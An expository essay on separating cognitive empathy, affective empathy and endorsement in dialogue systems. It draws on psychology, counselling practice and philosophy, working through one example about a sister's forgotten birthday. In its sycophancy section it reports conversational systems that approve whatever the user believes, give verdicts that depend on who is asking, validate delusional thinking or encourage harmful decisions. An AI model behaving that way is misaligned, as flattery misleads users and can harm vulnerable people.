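# Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and endorsement as separate targets for dialogue systems

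## Understanding, shared feeling and approval

In psychology, empathy covers the ways one person takes in and responds to another's thoughts and feelings. Most psychologists distinguish at least two kinds. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks and feels, and affective or emotional empathy is feeling something in response. Endorsement, which means agreeing with the person, is separate from both. These distinctions now matter outside psychology because people take their troubles to dialogue systems, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that converse in ordinary language. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites recent surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

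A dialogue system might receive this message: "My sister forgot my birthday again, so I told our parents about the debt she asked me to keep secret. Now she won't speak to me and I'm so hurt."

One possible reply is "You felt overlooked for another year, and now that she has gone silent you feel shut out as well." It only describes the writer's state. A system could also reply "Oh, that makes me so sad for you," which expresses a feeling but contains almost nothing about what happened and would fit the death of a dog equally well. A third reply, "You were right to tell them. She had it coming," judges what the writer did. Someone could give it without understanding why the birthday mattered and without feeling anything.

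A kind friend might express understanding, shared feeling and approval all at once, so the differences are easy to miss. They are clearest when a reply goes wrong. The friend could describe the writer as hurt when the writer is more ashamed, express sadness insincerely, or give undeserved approval. Whether approval is deserved depends on the sister, the debt and the promise, not on the writer's state of mind.

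### The terms

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, feels and sees in their situation, without necessarily feeling it too. Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin (2017), in *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, connect it with what psychologists traditionally call theory of mind, the capacity to infer other people's beliefs and intentions. In the example, a listener can work out more than that the writer is hurt. A listener who notices "again" and "so" can tell that the writer sees the forgotten birthday as a repetition and the disclosure as a response to it. The listener could also try to work out the sister's side, which the message leaves out.

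Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Batchelder and colleagues require that the other person's state cause the response and that the response suit that state, so cheerfulness at a friend's financial ruin does not qualify. They count both sharing the same emotion and reacting with a different but appropriate one. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) adopts a stricter definition by de Vignemont and Singer, with four conditions: the empathizer is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other person's, it arises from observing or imagining what the other feels, and the empathizer knows that the other person is its source. The last condition rules out emotional contagion. *What is Sympathy?* gives the example of becoming joyful at a party without noticing that the other guests are the cause. A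 friend who hears about the birthday and feels angry on the writer's behalf would probably meet the first definition but not the second, because the friend does not share the writer's hurt.

Emotional validation is telling a person that their feeling is understandable, as in "Of course it hurts when your sister forgets you and then stops speaking to you." This doesn't require agreeing that the writer's account is accurate or that telling the parents was right, though people disagree about how much approval such a sentence implies.

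Endorsement is agreeing that a person's account of events, moral judgment or action is right. The sister message contains all three, and a listener can judge each separately. The account is that the sister forgot, though she may have been ill or posted a card that never arrived. The moral judgment, implied by "so", is that forgetting was a wrong that deserved a response. The action is breaking a confidence. Someone could accept that the sister forgot, agree that this was unkind, and still think the disclosure was far worse than the offence.

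Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user beyond what the facts or merits support. A single "you were right" is an endorsement, but it does not establish sycophancy, because the user may deserve it and because sycophancy is a pattern. Suppose the sister also writes in and describes the same events. If the system told the writer that the disclosure was fair but tells the sister that it was a betrayal, its verdict depends on who is asking. The Association for Psychological Science attributes the problem to design, because developers build many systems to be helpful and agreeable, and such systems can reinforce what a person already believes. It mentions extreme cases in which researchers documented conversational systems that validated delusional thinking or encouraged harmful decisions.

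### How psychologists divide empathy

The best-known division of empathy comes from a questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which Mark Davis published in 1980 and tested further in 1983. It has four scales of seven statements each, and respondents choose one of five ratings for how well each statement describes them. Eckerd College's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* describes perspective taking as the tendency to adopt other people's point of view in everyday life, and fantasy as the tendency to imagine oneself in the place of fictional characters. Empathic concern covers sympathy and compassion, with items such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." Personal distress is discomfort at other people's extreme distress, as in "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me."

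Researchers commonly count perspective taking and fantasy as cognitive, and empathic concern and personal distress as affective. Both affective traits involve feeling something because another person does, but only empathic concern is much use to that person. A friend with high empathic concern who hears about the silent sister wants to comfort the writer, whereas a friend with high personal distress may mostly want the conversation to end.

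Batchelder and colleagues list several criticisms of the index: some critics hold that the fantasy scale measures imagination more than empathy, one factor analysis cast doubt on personal distress as a core component, and other work found that the four-scale model fits the data poorly. Statements that begin "I try to" may also measure a person's willingness to take another's perspective rather than their ability to do it. Batchelder and colleagues built their own questionnaire partly to separate ability from drive. They began with 89 items from established instruments and asked four psychologists to sort each as cognitive, affective or neither. All four agreed on a cognitive or affective label for only 39, which suggests that even specialists cannot cleanly sort much of what is called empathy into thinking and feeling.

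Jamil Zaki and Kevin Ochsner, psychologists who work with brain imaging, divide empathy into three component processes. Experience sharing is taking on another person's bodily and emotional state. Mentalizing is reasoning explicitly about what the other person believes, wants or feels, using everyday theories about how situations affect people. Concern is the motivation to help the person whose state one has shared or understood. Zaki (2014) later revised the scheme in *Empathy*, keeping experience sharing and mentalizing but placing alongside them mind perception, which means detecting that there is a mind to share with or reason about.

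Davis, Sara Konrath, Fritz Breithaupt and others argue that researchers should stop using the single word "empathy" in scientific claims. Their paper, *What we talk about when we talk about empathy*, is in press in 2026 at *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, it identifies two naming errors in the literature. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, emotional contagion, perspective taking and compassionate concern are all called "empathy" although they involve different psychological mechanisms. The jangle fallacy is giving different names to what is essentially one thing. The paper proposes keeping "empathy universe" as a loose heading and stating findings in narrower terms. Perspective taking is building an internal model of another person's thoughts or feelings.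 Vicarious affect is an emotion that arises from observing a similar one in someone else. Sympathy or compassion is concern for another's welfare together with a wish to relieve their suffering. Davis applies these distinctions to AI by asking, "Are you getting messages that indicate you've been understood? Are you receiving compassion?"

None of these schemes includes approval. Davis has no scale for it, Zaki and Ochsner have no process for it, and it is not among the terms that the Association for Psychological Science reports from the new lexicon. It is harder to determine what the public means by "empathy". An account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study that found little general consensus on what empathy is, among researchers or ordinary people, and suggests that avoiding the term would often be clearer.

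Concern is the component closest to approval, but it can also lead to disapproval. Someone who wants the writer's life to go well may think the kindest thing to say is that the writer owes an apology. Validation is also close to approval. The Association for Psychological Science counts validating a person's experiences among the everyday meanings of empathy, and in casual speech "validating" can easily come to mean agreeing.

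The absence of approval from the lists is weaker evidence than it looks. A factor analysis can find only components that its items represent, and Batchelder and colleagues drew theirs from existing empathy questionnaires. If none of those items measured whether respondents tend to side with people in trouble, the analysis could not have found a factor for it. The schemes show that psychologists can describe and measure empathy at length without mentioning approval, but not whether the two are connected in practice.

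### Whether understanding and feeling come apart

The evidence that cognitive and affective empathy are separate is more direct, because one can be impaired without the other. The standard example is psychopathy. According to Batchelder and colleagues, people with psychopathy have marked deficits in affective empathy but intact cognitive empathy, so they can tell what others feel without sharing the feeling. Such a person might read the sister message accurately and use that reading to manipulate its writer. However, Batchelder and colleagues also describe an experiment in which participants watched videos of people in pain, either simply observing or following an instruction to try to empathize. The results suggested that psychopathy reduces the drive to empathize more than the ability.

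Autism is often described as the opposite case, with cognitive empathy impaired and affective empathy intact or even heightened. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* (Shalev and Uzefovsky, 2020) reports many findings that fit this pattern and some that do not. One study found that young autistic children displayed emotional empathy less often than other children. Another tested how well autistic participants read mental states from photographs of eyes and sorted them into five subgroups, two of which did as well as the comparison group.

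Brain injuries provide evidence for separating cognitive from affective empathy that does not depend on diagnostic categories. Scans of healthy people show activity in many regions during empathy tasks, but they don't show which regions the tasks require. *Inability to empathize* (Hillis, 2013) addresses this question by reviewing patients who lost empathy after damage to a specific part of the brain. Lesion work by Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009) points to a double dissociation. Damage to regions that respond to others' emotions as if to one's own impaired the sharing of feeling, while damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, impaired reasoning about other minds. The two capacities also develop at different ages. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, long before they show any sign of reasoning about what someone else believes.

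Cognitive and affective empathy are separable but related. Shalev and Uzefovsky gave two empathy questionnaires to 671 Israeli students and found that cognitive and emotional scores rose together, with a correlation of about 0.37 on Davis's index and 0.43 on the Empathy Quotient. Either score therefore accounts for roughly 13 to 18% of the variation in the other. On Davis's index, about a third of the students scored at least one standard deviation higher on one kind of empathy than on the other. The scores are self-reported, and people who like to think of themselves as empathic may overrate themselves on both, so the true overlap between the capacities could be smaller.

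Cognitive and affective empathy can help or hinder each other in the moment. Zaki describes tasks in which an observer must suppress their own view to reason about another person's false belief. Yet both sharing feelings and mentalizing predict how accurately people read others and how willing they are to help. Shalev and Uzefovsky cite a meta-analysis of brain scans on empathy for pain. When participants saw pictures of someone getting hurt, the overlap with regions for cognitive empathy was limited. When they had only a cue that another person was receiving a painful stimulus, regions for both kinds of empathy became active together, presumably because participants had to work out what was happening before they could respond to it. A written message is more like the cue than the picture, because the reader can't see the writer's face and has to reconstruct the scene with the parents before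 feeling much.

Laboratory methods also exaggerate the split somewhat. Studies of experience sharing tend to show bare images of pain and require no inference, while studies of mentalizing tend to use written stories with little emotion, so it is unsurprising that they find different brain systems. Recent reviews take a middle position. Niazi (2026), in *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, concludes that the components interact in real social life but that illness or treatment can change one more than the other. He also concludes that training and brain stimulation change cognitive empathy more reliably than affective empathy. His paper is a single-author narrative review that uses his own evidence ranking, but on this point it agrees with most of the field.

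### When the responder is software

All the psychological schemes place empathy inside the listener. Davis's index relies on people's reports of their inner tendencies, and de Vignemont and Singer's definition starts with an emotional state in the empathizer. With a large language model, a program that has learned from vast quantities of text to produce more of it, an observer has little to go on besides the words. The Association for Psychological Science asserts that these models have no emotions, but even someone less sure of that would face the measurement problem. If a chatbot filled in Davis's questionnaire and reported many tender, concerned feelings, its answers would just be more generated text.

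Observers can score expressed empathy, which is the understanding or feeling that a reply's words convey, whatever lies behind them. The preprint *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* starts from the same gap, since longstanding models centre on the empathizer's embodied emotional experience, which AI lacks, yet users often report feeling cared for. In response, the preprint proposes an alternative definition of empathy. One conceivable definition for software would count a reply as empathic if the recipient feels supported. But approval, such as "You were right to tell them", may produce that feeling rather well, so this definition would need a further condition to keep approval from counting as empathy.

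Affective empathy, cognitive empathy and endorsement differ in how well they can be judged from text alone. Affective empathy is the hardest to judge, because readers can see the sentence "that makes me so sad for you" but cannot check whether the system feels sad. Cognitive empathy is easier, because the writer can say whether "overlooked" and "shut out" were accurate. A reply that misreads the quarrel as a dispute about money has failed at understanding, however the system works internally. Endorsement can be judged almost entirely from the text. Telling someone that they were right expresses approval of what they did, and they can act on it whether or not the system actually approves.

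In practice, these elements occur together. The Association for Psychological Science observes that an AI system almost always answers a painful story with some mixture of acknowledgment, reassurance, reflection and support. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, told the association that such replies impress people because the model produces a kind of average of countless human attempts at consolation, without the clumsiness. If he is right, that average presumably includes the human habit of comforting friends by taking their side.

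This makes a single score for "empathy" hard to interpret. Suppose the system answers the sister message with "I'm so sorry, being forgotten like that must have stung, and you had every right to tell your parents," and a rater gives it five out of five. The rater could have been rewarding the accurate guess about the sting, the expression of sorrow or the verdict on the disclosure, and a developer can't tell which from the score. Asking raters a separate question about each would show this. A rater can answer the question about endorsement from the reply alone, by checking whether it contains words like "every right". To judge whether the reply is sycophantic, the rater also needs a view, independent of the writer's, of whether a forgotten birthday justifies giving away a sister's secret.

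## The view that a listener can acknowledge without approving

Counsellors learn to tell a client that being forgotten must have stung without adding that the client had every right to retaliate. A therapist who treats self-injury, or a nurse who talks to a heavy drinker, has to keep the trust of someone whose behaviour they hope will change, and either condemning or approving of that behaviour would get in the way. Person-centred therapy, motivational interviewing and dialectical behaviour therapy all train people to acknowledge without approving. The strongest case that the two are separable comes from these approaches, because their practitioners aim to separate them in ordinary work, often with clients whose conduct nobody would want to approve of.

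### Carl Rogers

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy, believed that clients change when their therapist is genuine, understands them accurately and accepts them unconditionally. In a 1957 paper he described empathic understanding as sensing the client's private world as if it were one's own, without losing the "as if". A therapist who read the sister message this way would see the forgotten birthday as the writer does, as an insult, without having to conclude that it was one. Rogers applied the same limit to feeling, wanting the therapist to sense the client's anger without mixing in their own. A friend who becomes angry on the writer's behalf is therefore doing more than Rogers asked for.

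His other term, unconditional positive regard, means warmly accepting everything the client brings, including feelings the client is ashamed of. The therapist affirms the client's value as a person but neither approves nor disapproves of what the client thinks and does. Rogers let therapists set limits on behaviour, but not on attitudes. A therapist could stop a child from breaking a window while accepting that the child wanted to break it. Similarly, if the writer admitted to having enjoyed getting the sister into trouble, Rogers would have tried to understand the enjoyment.

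The reason for a therapist to hold back praise is less obvious. Rogers thought that much psychological trouble comes from conditional approval, because people learn in childhood which feelings win affection and stop admitting to the others, even to themselves. A therapist who says "you were right to tell them" shows the client that the therapist is passing judgment and that the next judgment might be unfavourable. The client may then leave out the awkward parts of the story.

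### Motivational interviewing

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing starting in the 1980s, at first for talking to people about harmful drinking and drug use. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, describes it as a specific evolution of Rogers's approach, with accurate empathy as the most obvious link. The main difference is that the counsellor has a direction in mind. Many clients both want and don't want to stop drinking, and the counsellor tries to bring out their own reasons for stopping.

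Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, state that "acceptance does not mean agreement or approval". They describe acceptance largely as not judging, disapproving, criticizing or shaming. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a US government guide for addiction counsellors, divides acceptance into four parts: valuing the client as a human being, trying to understand the client's point of view, respecting the client's right to decide, and recognizing the client's strengths and values. A listener could offer all four to the writer of the sister message. "What you do about your sister now is up to you" respects the writer's right to decide and leaves open whether the last decision was a good one.

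SAMHSA also describes acceptance as "respect for and approval of the client", but adds that this doesn't mean agreeing with everything the client says. The word "approval" seems to contradict Miller and Rollnick, but the two descriptions are compatible if the approval is of the person and not of the person's opinions or conduct. Miller and Rollnick's (2012) *Glossary of Motivational Interviewing Terms* defines valuing a client as prizing the worth and potential of every human being. That includes the writer's sister, so a counsellor who values the writer in this sense has not taken the writer's side against her.

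Motivational interviewing also limits the role of feeling. Miller and Rollnick define compassion as an intention to put the client's welfare first, and they distinguish it from sympathy or pity. They warn that sympathetic feelings can lead a helper to try to fix the problem or to make unjust decisions in someone's favour. A listener who felt very sorry for the writer might do this and forget that the sister has a side. If they are right, affective empathy can lead people into endorsement, and a helper can care about the writer while keeping that feeling in check.

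The main technique is reflective listening, in which the counsellor guesses what the client means, states the guess and lets the client correct it. SAMHSA gives the example of a client who says "I drink because I am lonely." This could mean that the client has lost a spouse, has trouble making friends or has nothing to say at family gatherings. The counsellor considers what else the client has mentioned, settles on "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends," and waits. The statement is the counsellor's best guess at the client's own view, so "as you see it" is implied. SAMHSA says one merit of the technique is that a counsellor can be supportive without agreeing with specific statements.

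That unspoken preface is easier to recognise in speech than in text. A counsellor who says "Your sister forgot you again" in a tentative voice is checking an interpretation. In a chat window, the same sentence could equally be read as a statement of fact. A text-based dialogue system has no tone of voice, but it can state the preface by writing "From what you describe" or "It seemed to you that".

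Counsellors do approve of some things. SAMHSA tells them to affirm clients' efforts and strengths but not to confuse this with praise, so "You have worked really hard" is better than "I am proud of you", which draws attention to the counsellor. Yet one of SAMHSA's sample affirmations endorses a client's plan for avoiding the temptation to drink by calling it a good idea.

Their reflections are selective too. SAMHSA instructs counsellors to draw out "change talk" (anything the client says in favour of changing) and to avoid reinforcing "sustain talk" (anything in favour of carrying on as before). Suppose the writer wants to make peace and says "I miss her, but she deserved it." A counsellor would probably reflect "I miss her" and not the rest, which influences where the conversation goes without approving of anything. Similarly, a listener who reflected only the writer's grievances could strengthen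 them without ever saying "you were right". A listener can therefore withhold approval from individual statements and still not be neutral.

### Marsha Linehan's levels of validation

Marsha Linehan, an American psychologist, developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who were chronically suicidal, many of whom had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. When therapists only pressed these clients to change, the clients felt blamed. When therapists only accepted them, the clients felt that nobody took their suffering seriously enough to do anything about it. Linehan's therapy combines the two, and validation is the accepting part. In 1997 she divided it into six levels:

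1. The therapist listens and pays attention.
2. The therapist accurately reflects what the client has said.
3. The therapist puts into words something the client has not said. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* advises phrasing this as a question and being willing to be wrong.
4. The therapist explains how the client's history or biology makes the response understandable.
5. The therapist tells the client that the response is reasonable given the present situation.
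6. The therapist is "radically genuine", treating the client as a capable equal and not as a fragile patient.

The therapist affirms whatever is sound in the client's response, even if that is only a small part of it. According to Swales and Heard, who write about the therapy for practitioners, it assumes that some component of any response is wise, functional and sensible, however dysfunctional the response looks from outside. They give the example of self-injury and attempted suicide, which for some clients may be the only way they have ever learned to reduce unbearable emotion. A therapist can acknowledge this as valid in view of what the client has learned and is trying to achieve. The same therapist gives the highest priority to stopping the behaviour, which makes this a strong example of acknowledging a response without approving of it.

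NHS Scotland likewise tells clinicians that validation "does not necessarily imply approval", and suggests helping patients distinguish between an experience, the reasons they give for it and the conclusions they draw from it. A listener who wants to acknowledge the sister message needs to make similar distinctions, because the message contains several things to acknowledge.

### Five claims about the sister message

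| What the reply affirms | A sentence that affirms it | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The writer feels hurt | "You're really hurt." | The writer is mostly ashamed |
| The hurt makes sense given how the writer sees things | "If it felt like proof that you don't matter to her, I can see why it hurts." | The birthday never felt like that to the writer |
| The events warrant the hurt | "Your sister has forgotten you more than once, and that's a good reason to be hurt." | The sister's card got lost in the post |
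| The writer's account of the sister is right | "She forgot you again, and it was thoughtless of her." | The sister was in hospital that week |
| Telling the parents was right | "You were right to tell your parents." | Keeping the promise mattered more than the slight |

The first two sentences are about the writer's mind, and the writer is in the best position to correct them. A listener can say both honestly without knowing anything about the sister, and together they complete the emotional validation. Of the last two sentences, one endorses the writer's account and judgment of the sister, and the other endorses what the writer did.

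Saying that the events warrant the hurt falls between acknowledging and approving. A listener who says this has not agreed that the writer should have told the parents, or even that the sister was much to blame. But the listener can't sincerely call the forgotten birthday a good reason to be hurt while doubting that the sister forgot it, and so has started to vouch for facts that only the writer has reported. A careful listener can avoid this by adding a condition: "If she did forget again, I'd understand anyone being hurt by that."

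A listener can accept one of these claims without being committed to the next. Someone can grant the first four and still think the disclosure was wrong. Conversely, a listener could think that the hurt is out of proportion but that the parents needed to know because the debt was dangerous. Understanding the feeling therefore does not logically require approving of the action.

A reply that stops at validation might read, "It sounds as though the birthday felt like proof that you come last with her, and the silence is making that worse. I can see why you're hurt." It is specific to this quarrel and includes a guess the writer can correct. Someone who thought the disclosure was a serious betrayal could send it without lying.

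### The trouble with "that makes sense"

The view looks weakest when a listener uses a common validating phrase such as "That makes sense." If the system gives this reply to the sister message, "that" could refer to the hurt or to telling the parents. A writer who is hoping for absolution will probably take it to mean telling the parents.

"Makes sense" is ambiguous as well. An engineer who says "It makes sense that the bridge collapsed" is explaining the collapse, while a friend who says "It makes sense to take the train" is recommending the train. When people say a person's action makes sense, they can mean that they see how it came about or that they think it was reasonable.

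Clinical writing does not always distinguish acknowledging a view from approving of it. Swales and Heard treat "makes sense" and "is valid" as equivalent, although in everyday English a valid point is a good one. NHS Scotland describes direct validation as acknowledging a thought, emotion or behaviour as "valid and legitimate for that person", and many patients would hear "legitimate" as approval. Research on dialogue systems has the same problem. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first defines emotional validation as acknowledging that a user's feelings make sense, then gives a broader description, citing Linehan, that includes acknowledging the person's thoughts and actions. Under the broader description, "It makes sense that you told your parents" might well count as emotional validation.

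Linehan's fourth and fifth levels of validation give different grounds for calling a response valid. Someone who was badly bitten by a dog as a child may be afraid of a neighbour's elderly spaniel. At the fourth level, a therapist can say that the fear makes sense given the bite, which explains the fear but leaves open whether the spaniel is dangerous. At the fifth, if the spaniel is loose and growling, the therapist can say that the fear makes sense given how the dog is behaving, and that anyone would be afraid. Palo Alto University describes behaviour that is valid because of a person's history as understandable, but "not necessarily acceptable or effective".

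A listener could validate the writer's hurt by history, saying "After growing up as the child everyone overlooked, of course this hit you hard." That remains true even if the sister's card got lost in the post. To validate the hurt by present facts, the listener could say "She promised to ring this year and didn't, so of course you're hurt," which is true only if the sister made that promise and didn't ring.

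Validating a feeling on the wrong grounds can do harm. A therapist who tells a client that the spaniel is dangerous confirms a mistake. A therapist who attributes the writer's hurt to childhood, when the sister really did break a promise, dismisses a reasonable complaint as a symptom. A dialogue system designed to play safe by always validating in terms of the past could make this second error.

The distinction removes part of the ambiguity. The client learns why the response is valid, but not whether the therapist means the feeling or the action. A therapist who says "Nobody in your family listened unless you made a scene, so it makes sense that you told your parents" explains the disclosure by the client's history without approving of it. One who says "Given what she did, it makes sense that you told your parents" justifies it by present facts, which is very close to saying "You were right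 to tell them." Validating an action by present facts can therefore amount to endorsing it, and a therapist using Linehan's fifth level may intend that. NHS Scotland's wording, that validation does not necessarily imply approval, is accurate, whereas the claim that it never involves approval would be false of Linehan's therapy.

Swales and Heard mention a further ground, the client's goals, which can help a listener disagree without moralizing. Telling the parents makes sense if the writer wanted the sister to feel as bad as the writer did, but much less sense if the writer wanted her to remember the next birthday. A listener can point this out without any view on whether the writer should have kept the promise.

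All of these grounds require knowledge. A therapist may have spent months learning a client's history and can ask about last week's events. A dialogue system that receives three sentences about a birthday has no information about the writer's childhood unless the writer has described it, and it has only one side of the quarrel. To validate by history, it would have to invent the history, and to validate by present facts, it would have to rely on the writer's account of them. It does have some evidence of how things look to the writer. An honest version of the phrase is therefore something like "It makes sense that you're hurt, given how this looked to you," which identifies both the feeling and the point of view. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI companions that draws partly on Linehan, includes a sample reply with the same structure, in which "It makes sense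 to be scared" comes before "From where you're standing".

A few extra words are enough to make the sentence accurate, but someone who wants to hear "you were right" may not notice them. Only experiments on readers can show how often that happens.

### What the trials can show

The clinical traditions have a large body of research behind them, but most of it does not isolate the effect of acknowledging without approving. SAMHSA cites an analysis of more than 200 randomized trials that found motivational interviewing effective for substance use disorders, and Miller and Rollnick count over 2,000 controlled trials across many fields. These trials test the whole method, including open questions, affirmations, reflections and guidance towards a goal. Since counsellors avoid approving of a client's drinking, clients probably do not need to hear that approval to benefit. But the same counsellors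 encourage every step towards change, so the trials do not show that clients would benefit without any approval.

SAMHSA also cites research in which counsellors who expressed more empathy had clients with better outcomes. This evidence is more relevant, but it is a correlation, and clients who are already keen to change may be easier to empathize with.

Pang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Edlund and colleagues in which validating statements reduced pain intensity in patients with chronic pain. This supports the idea that acknowledgement can help when there is little to endorse, since a patient's pain involves no dispute with another person. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about quarrels, where the person may want to be told who is right as well as comforted.

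In Pang and colleagues' data, people recognized validating replies fairly reliably but disagreed more about when one was called for. The researchers trained a classifier to label replies in English and Japanese as validating or not, and had crowd workers check 100 replies in each language. The workers' judgments matched the labels 85% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.752 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Native speakers also read 200 messages and judged whether a validating reply should come next. Their judgments matched the labels 72% of the time on average, and their agreement with one another was only 0.448. Both tasks used a single yes-or-no label, which can hide approval just as a single empathy score can.

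The small language models in the study were much less selective about validation than a counsellor would be. About 36% of replies in the original conversations were validating. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, called for validation in about 90% of turns when given no examples to learn from, a figure calculated from its reported precision and recall. Larger and newer models may do better. Clinicians learn when to validate as well as how, and a system can overuse validation without endorsing anything.

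A direct test of the clinicians' view would vary acknowledgement and approval independently. Researchers could ask people to describe a real quarrel, then randomly assign each person a reply that acknowledges their feelings, approves of what they did, does both or does neither. They would measure how much better people felt and how well understood they felt, and would also ask, "Did this reply tell you that you were right?" If people who received only acknowledgement often answered yes, it would show that readers often take acknowledgement as approval even when the writer keeps the two separate.

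## The view that empathy already carries approval

Counsellors try to share a client's feelings without deciding whether those feelings are justified. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argued that sharing a feeling and approving of it are the same thing, which would make this impossible. Psychologists have since tested a social version of the idea, that people who see someone show empathy take it as a sign of approval. This could be true even if Smith was wrong, since people might hear "I feel for you" as taking sides whatever the speaker meant.

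### Adam Smith on sympathy

Smith used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment, so the word comes close to what psychologists now call affective empathy. He thought it works through imagination. If our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense his pain, so we imagine ourselves in his place and feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. What we feel therefore depends more on the situation than on the other person's display of emotion. A man shouting in anger tends to turn us against him until we learn what provoked him, and someone wailing mostly makes us ask what happened.

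The listener then judges the other person's response by comparing it with their own imagined one. A friend who hears about the birthday imagines having a sister who forgot. If the friend ends up as hurt as the writer, the writer's hurt will seem suitable to its cause, but if the friend feels only mild annoyance, it will seem excessive. Smith concludes that to approve of a passion as suitable to its object is "the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize" with it. He compares this with approving of opinions. If the arguments that convince you also convince me, I can't help approving of your conviction.

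Sympathy comes in degrees, so approval does too. Smith believed that most people feel more grief and resentment over private injuries than a spectator can share, and that we call the excess "weakness" or "fury". On his account, a typical listener would share some of the writer's hurt and disapprove of the rest.

Smith admitted that people sometimes seem to approve without feeling anything. We may find a joke funny while too gloomy to laugh at it, and we approve of a stranger's grief for his father even if we are too busy to be moved. He explained that we know from experience that we would normally laugh or grieve. This saves the theory but weakens it, because approving of a feeling now requires only the judgment that one would normally share it, and someone can make that judgment without feeling anything.

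Smith's theory also allows sympathy to be inaccurate. We blush for a rude man who is not ashamed, and we pity someone who has lost his reason but is laughing and singing. In both cases we sympathize with a feeling the other person does not have. A friend could similarly feel crushed on the writer's behalf when the writer is mostly angry. Smith would count this as sympathy, although it is a failure of cognitive empathy.

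Approving of a feeling also does not settle whether an action was right. Smith judged actions partly by whether the feeling behind them suited its cause and partly by the good or harm they aimed at or tended to produce. Someone could fully share the writer's resentment and still think telling the parents did the sister too much harm.

People in distress may want more from a friend than this. Smith observed that we care much more about whether friends share our resentments than whether they share our friendships, and that friends "can hardly avoid being enemies to those with whom we are at variance". A friend who says only that the writer must feel hurt might seem to be avoiding the subject of the sister.

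### The argument from appraisal

A more recent route to Smith's conclusion starts from appraisals, meaning people's readings of what happened, why, and who is to blame:

1. Emotions rest on appraisals.
2. Sharing someone's emotion means taking up its appraisal.
3. Taking up an appraisal is a form of agreement.

If these claims are true, a listener who shares the writer's hurt has already agreed with the writer about something.

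Much of the argument's appeal comes from the work of the philosopher Olivia Bailey. In *Empathy with vicious perspectives* (2021), she describes grief as exhaustion, tears and a loss of interest in ordinary pleasures, unified by a perception of the death as an awful loss that calls for such a response. Grief therefore seems appropriate to the person grieving. Bailey defines empathy as imaginatively adopting another person's perspective and feeling an emotion that matches or harmonizes with theirs. Someone who empathizes with a grieving person would then also see the death as an awful loss, and to that extent see the grief as appropriate.

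Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, argues that only empathy can provide a particular kind of understanding, a direct grasp of how another person's emotion is intelligible. A listener who merely works out that the writer felt slighted would lack this. But an emotion can be intelligible without being correct. A listener might grasp directly how being forgotten could feel like a betrayal and still conclude that it wasn't one.

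Few people would dispute that the hurt in the sister message rests on an appraisal that forgetting the birthday was a slight. Bailey does not insist that every emotion works this way, and a bad mood after a poor night's sleep may not be about anything. More importantly, an appraisal need not be a belief. Someone who knows that the neighbour's spaniel is harmless may still see it as dangerous and be afraid of it, in which case they don't agree with their own fear.

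How a listener comes to share an emotion determines whether they also take up its appraisal. Emotion Researcher's *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy* quotes a fairly standard definition by the philosopher Heidi Maibom, on which someone empathizes by feeling an emotion for another person, either because they perceive or believe that the other person feels it or because they imagine being in that person's circumstances. A father whose small daughter is sobbing over a burst balloon may be sad because she is. His sadness is about her, and he doesn't have to think that a burst balloon is a serious loss. A friend could likewise be sad about the writer's misery without forming a view of the birthday.

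This is harder with anger. A friend who is angry on the writer's behalf is usually angry at someone, most obviously the sister. A listener who wants to stay out of the quarrel can therefore share the writer's sadness more safely than the writer's anger.

The weakest claim is that taking up an appraisal is a form of agreement. Bailey points out that an empathizer responds to a scenario they imagine, not one they believe is real. Someone reading a crime novel can share the murderer's fear as the detective approaches. A friend can likewise share the writer's hurt by imagining that the sister forgot again, while suspecting that her card got lost in the post. The argument therefore uses "taking up" in two senses, since a listener only has to imagine the appraisal to share the feeling but has to believe it to agree. Smith's comparison with opinions has the same weakness, because people can try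 out an opinion for the sake of argument without adopting it.

### Whether imagination suspends a listener's values

Imagining different values may be harder than imagining different facts. Bailey develops this difficulty into a puzzle about virtue. In Bailey's example, a morally mediocre person walks past an expensive, unguarded pile of pears at a market and feels tempted to pocket one, while a thoroughly honest person never sees the pears as an opportunity to steal. Bailey takes this picture of virtue from the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that when virtue requires something, a virtuous person does not weigh the attractions of doing otherwise, because those attractions no longer count as reasons.

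The honest person would have to see the theft as attractive, at least in imagination, to empathize with the tempted shopper. On McDowell's view they can't, so virtue seems to rule out empathy with bad attitudes. Sofroni (2025), in *Empathy and virtue*, discusses the same problem using the example of George, a man who is afraid of mice, and remarks that people seem to move further from empathy with their less virtuous neighbours as they become more virtuous.

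Bailey also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Virtuous people attend to what others need, and people may need empathy even when their outlook is mildly bad, such as when they are jealous of a friend's success. So virtue would sometimes require the empathy it seemed to rule out. Bailey outlines two possible solutions but says each raises new problems.

The puzzle suggests that sharing a feeling involves sharing some of its evaluation, even in imagination. Otherwise, an honest person could share the temptation as easily as a reader shares a fictional murderer's fear. But the example of the mediocre shopper, who is tempted to take the pear and still resolves not to, shows how little agreement this involves. If someone can be tempted by a theft while disapproving of it, someone who feels the temptation only on another person's behalf can surely disapprove too.

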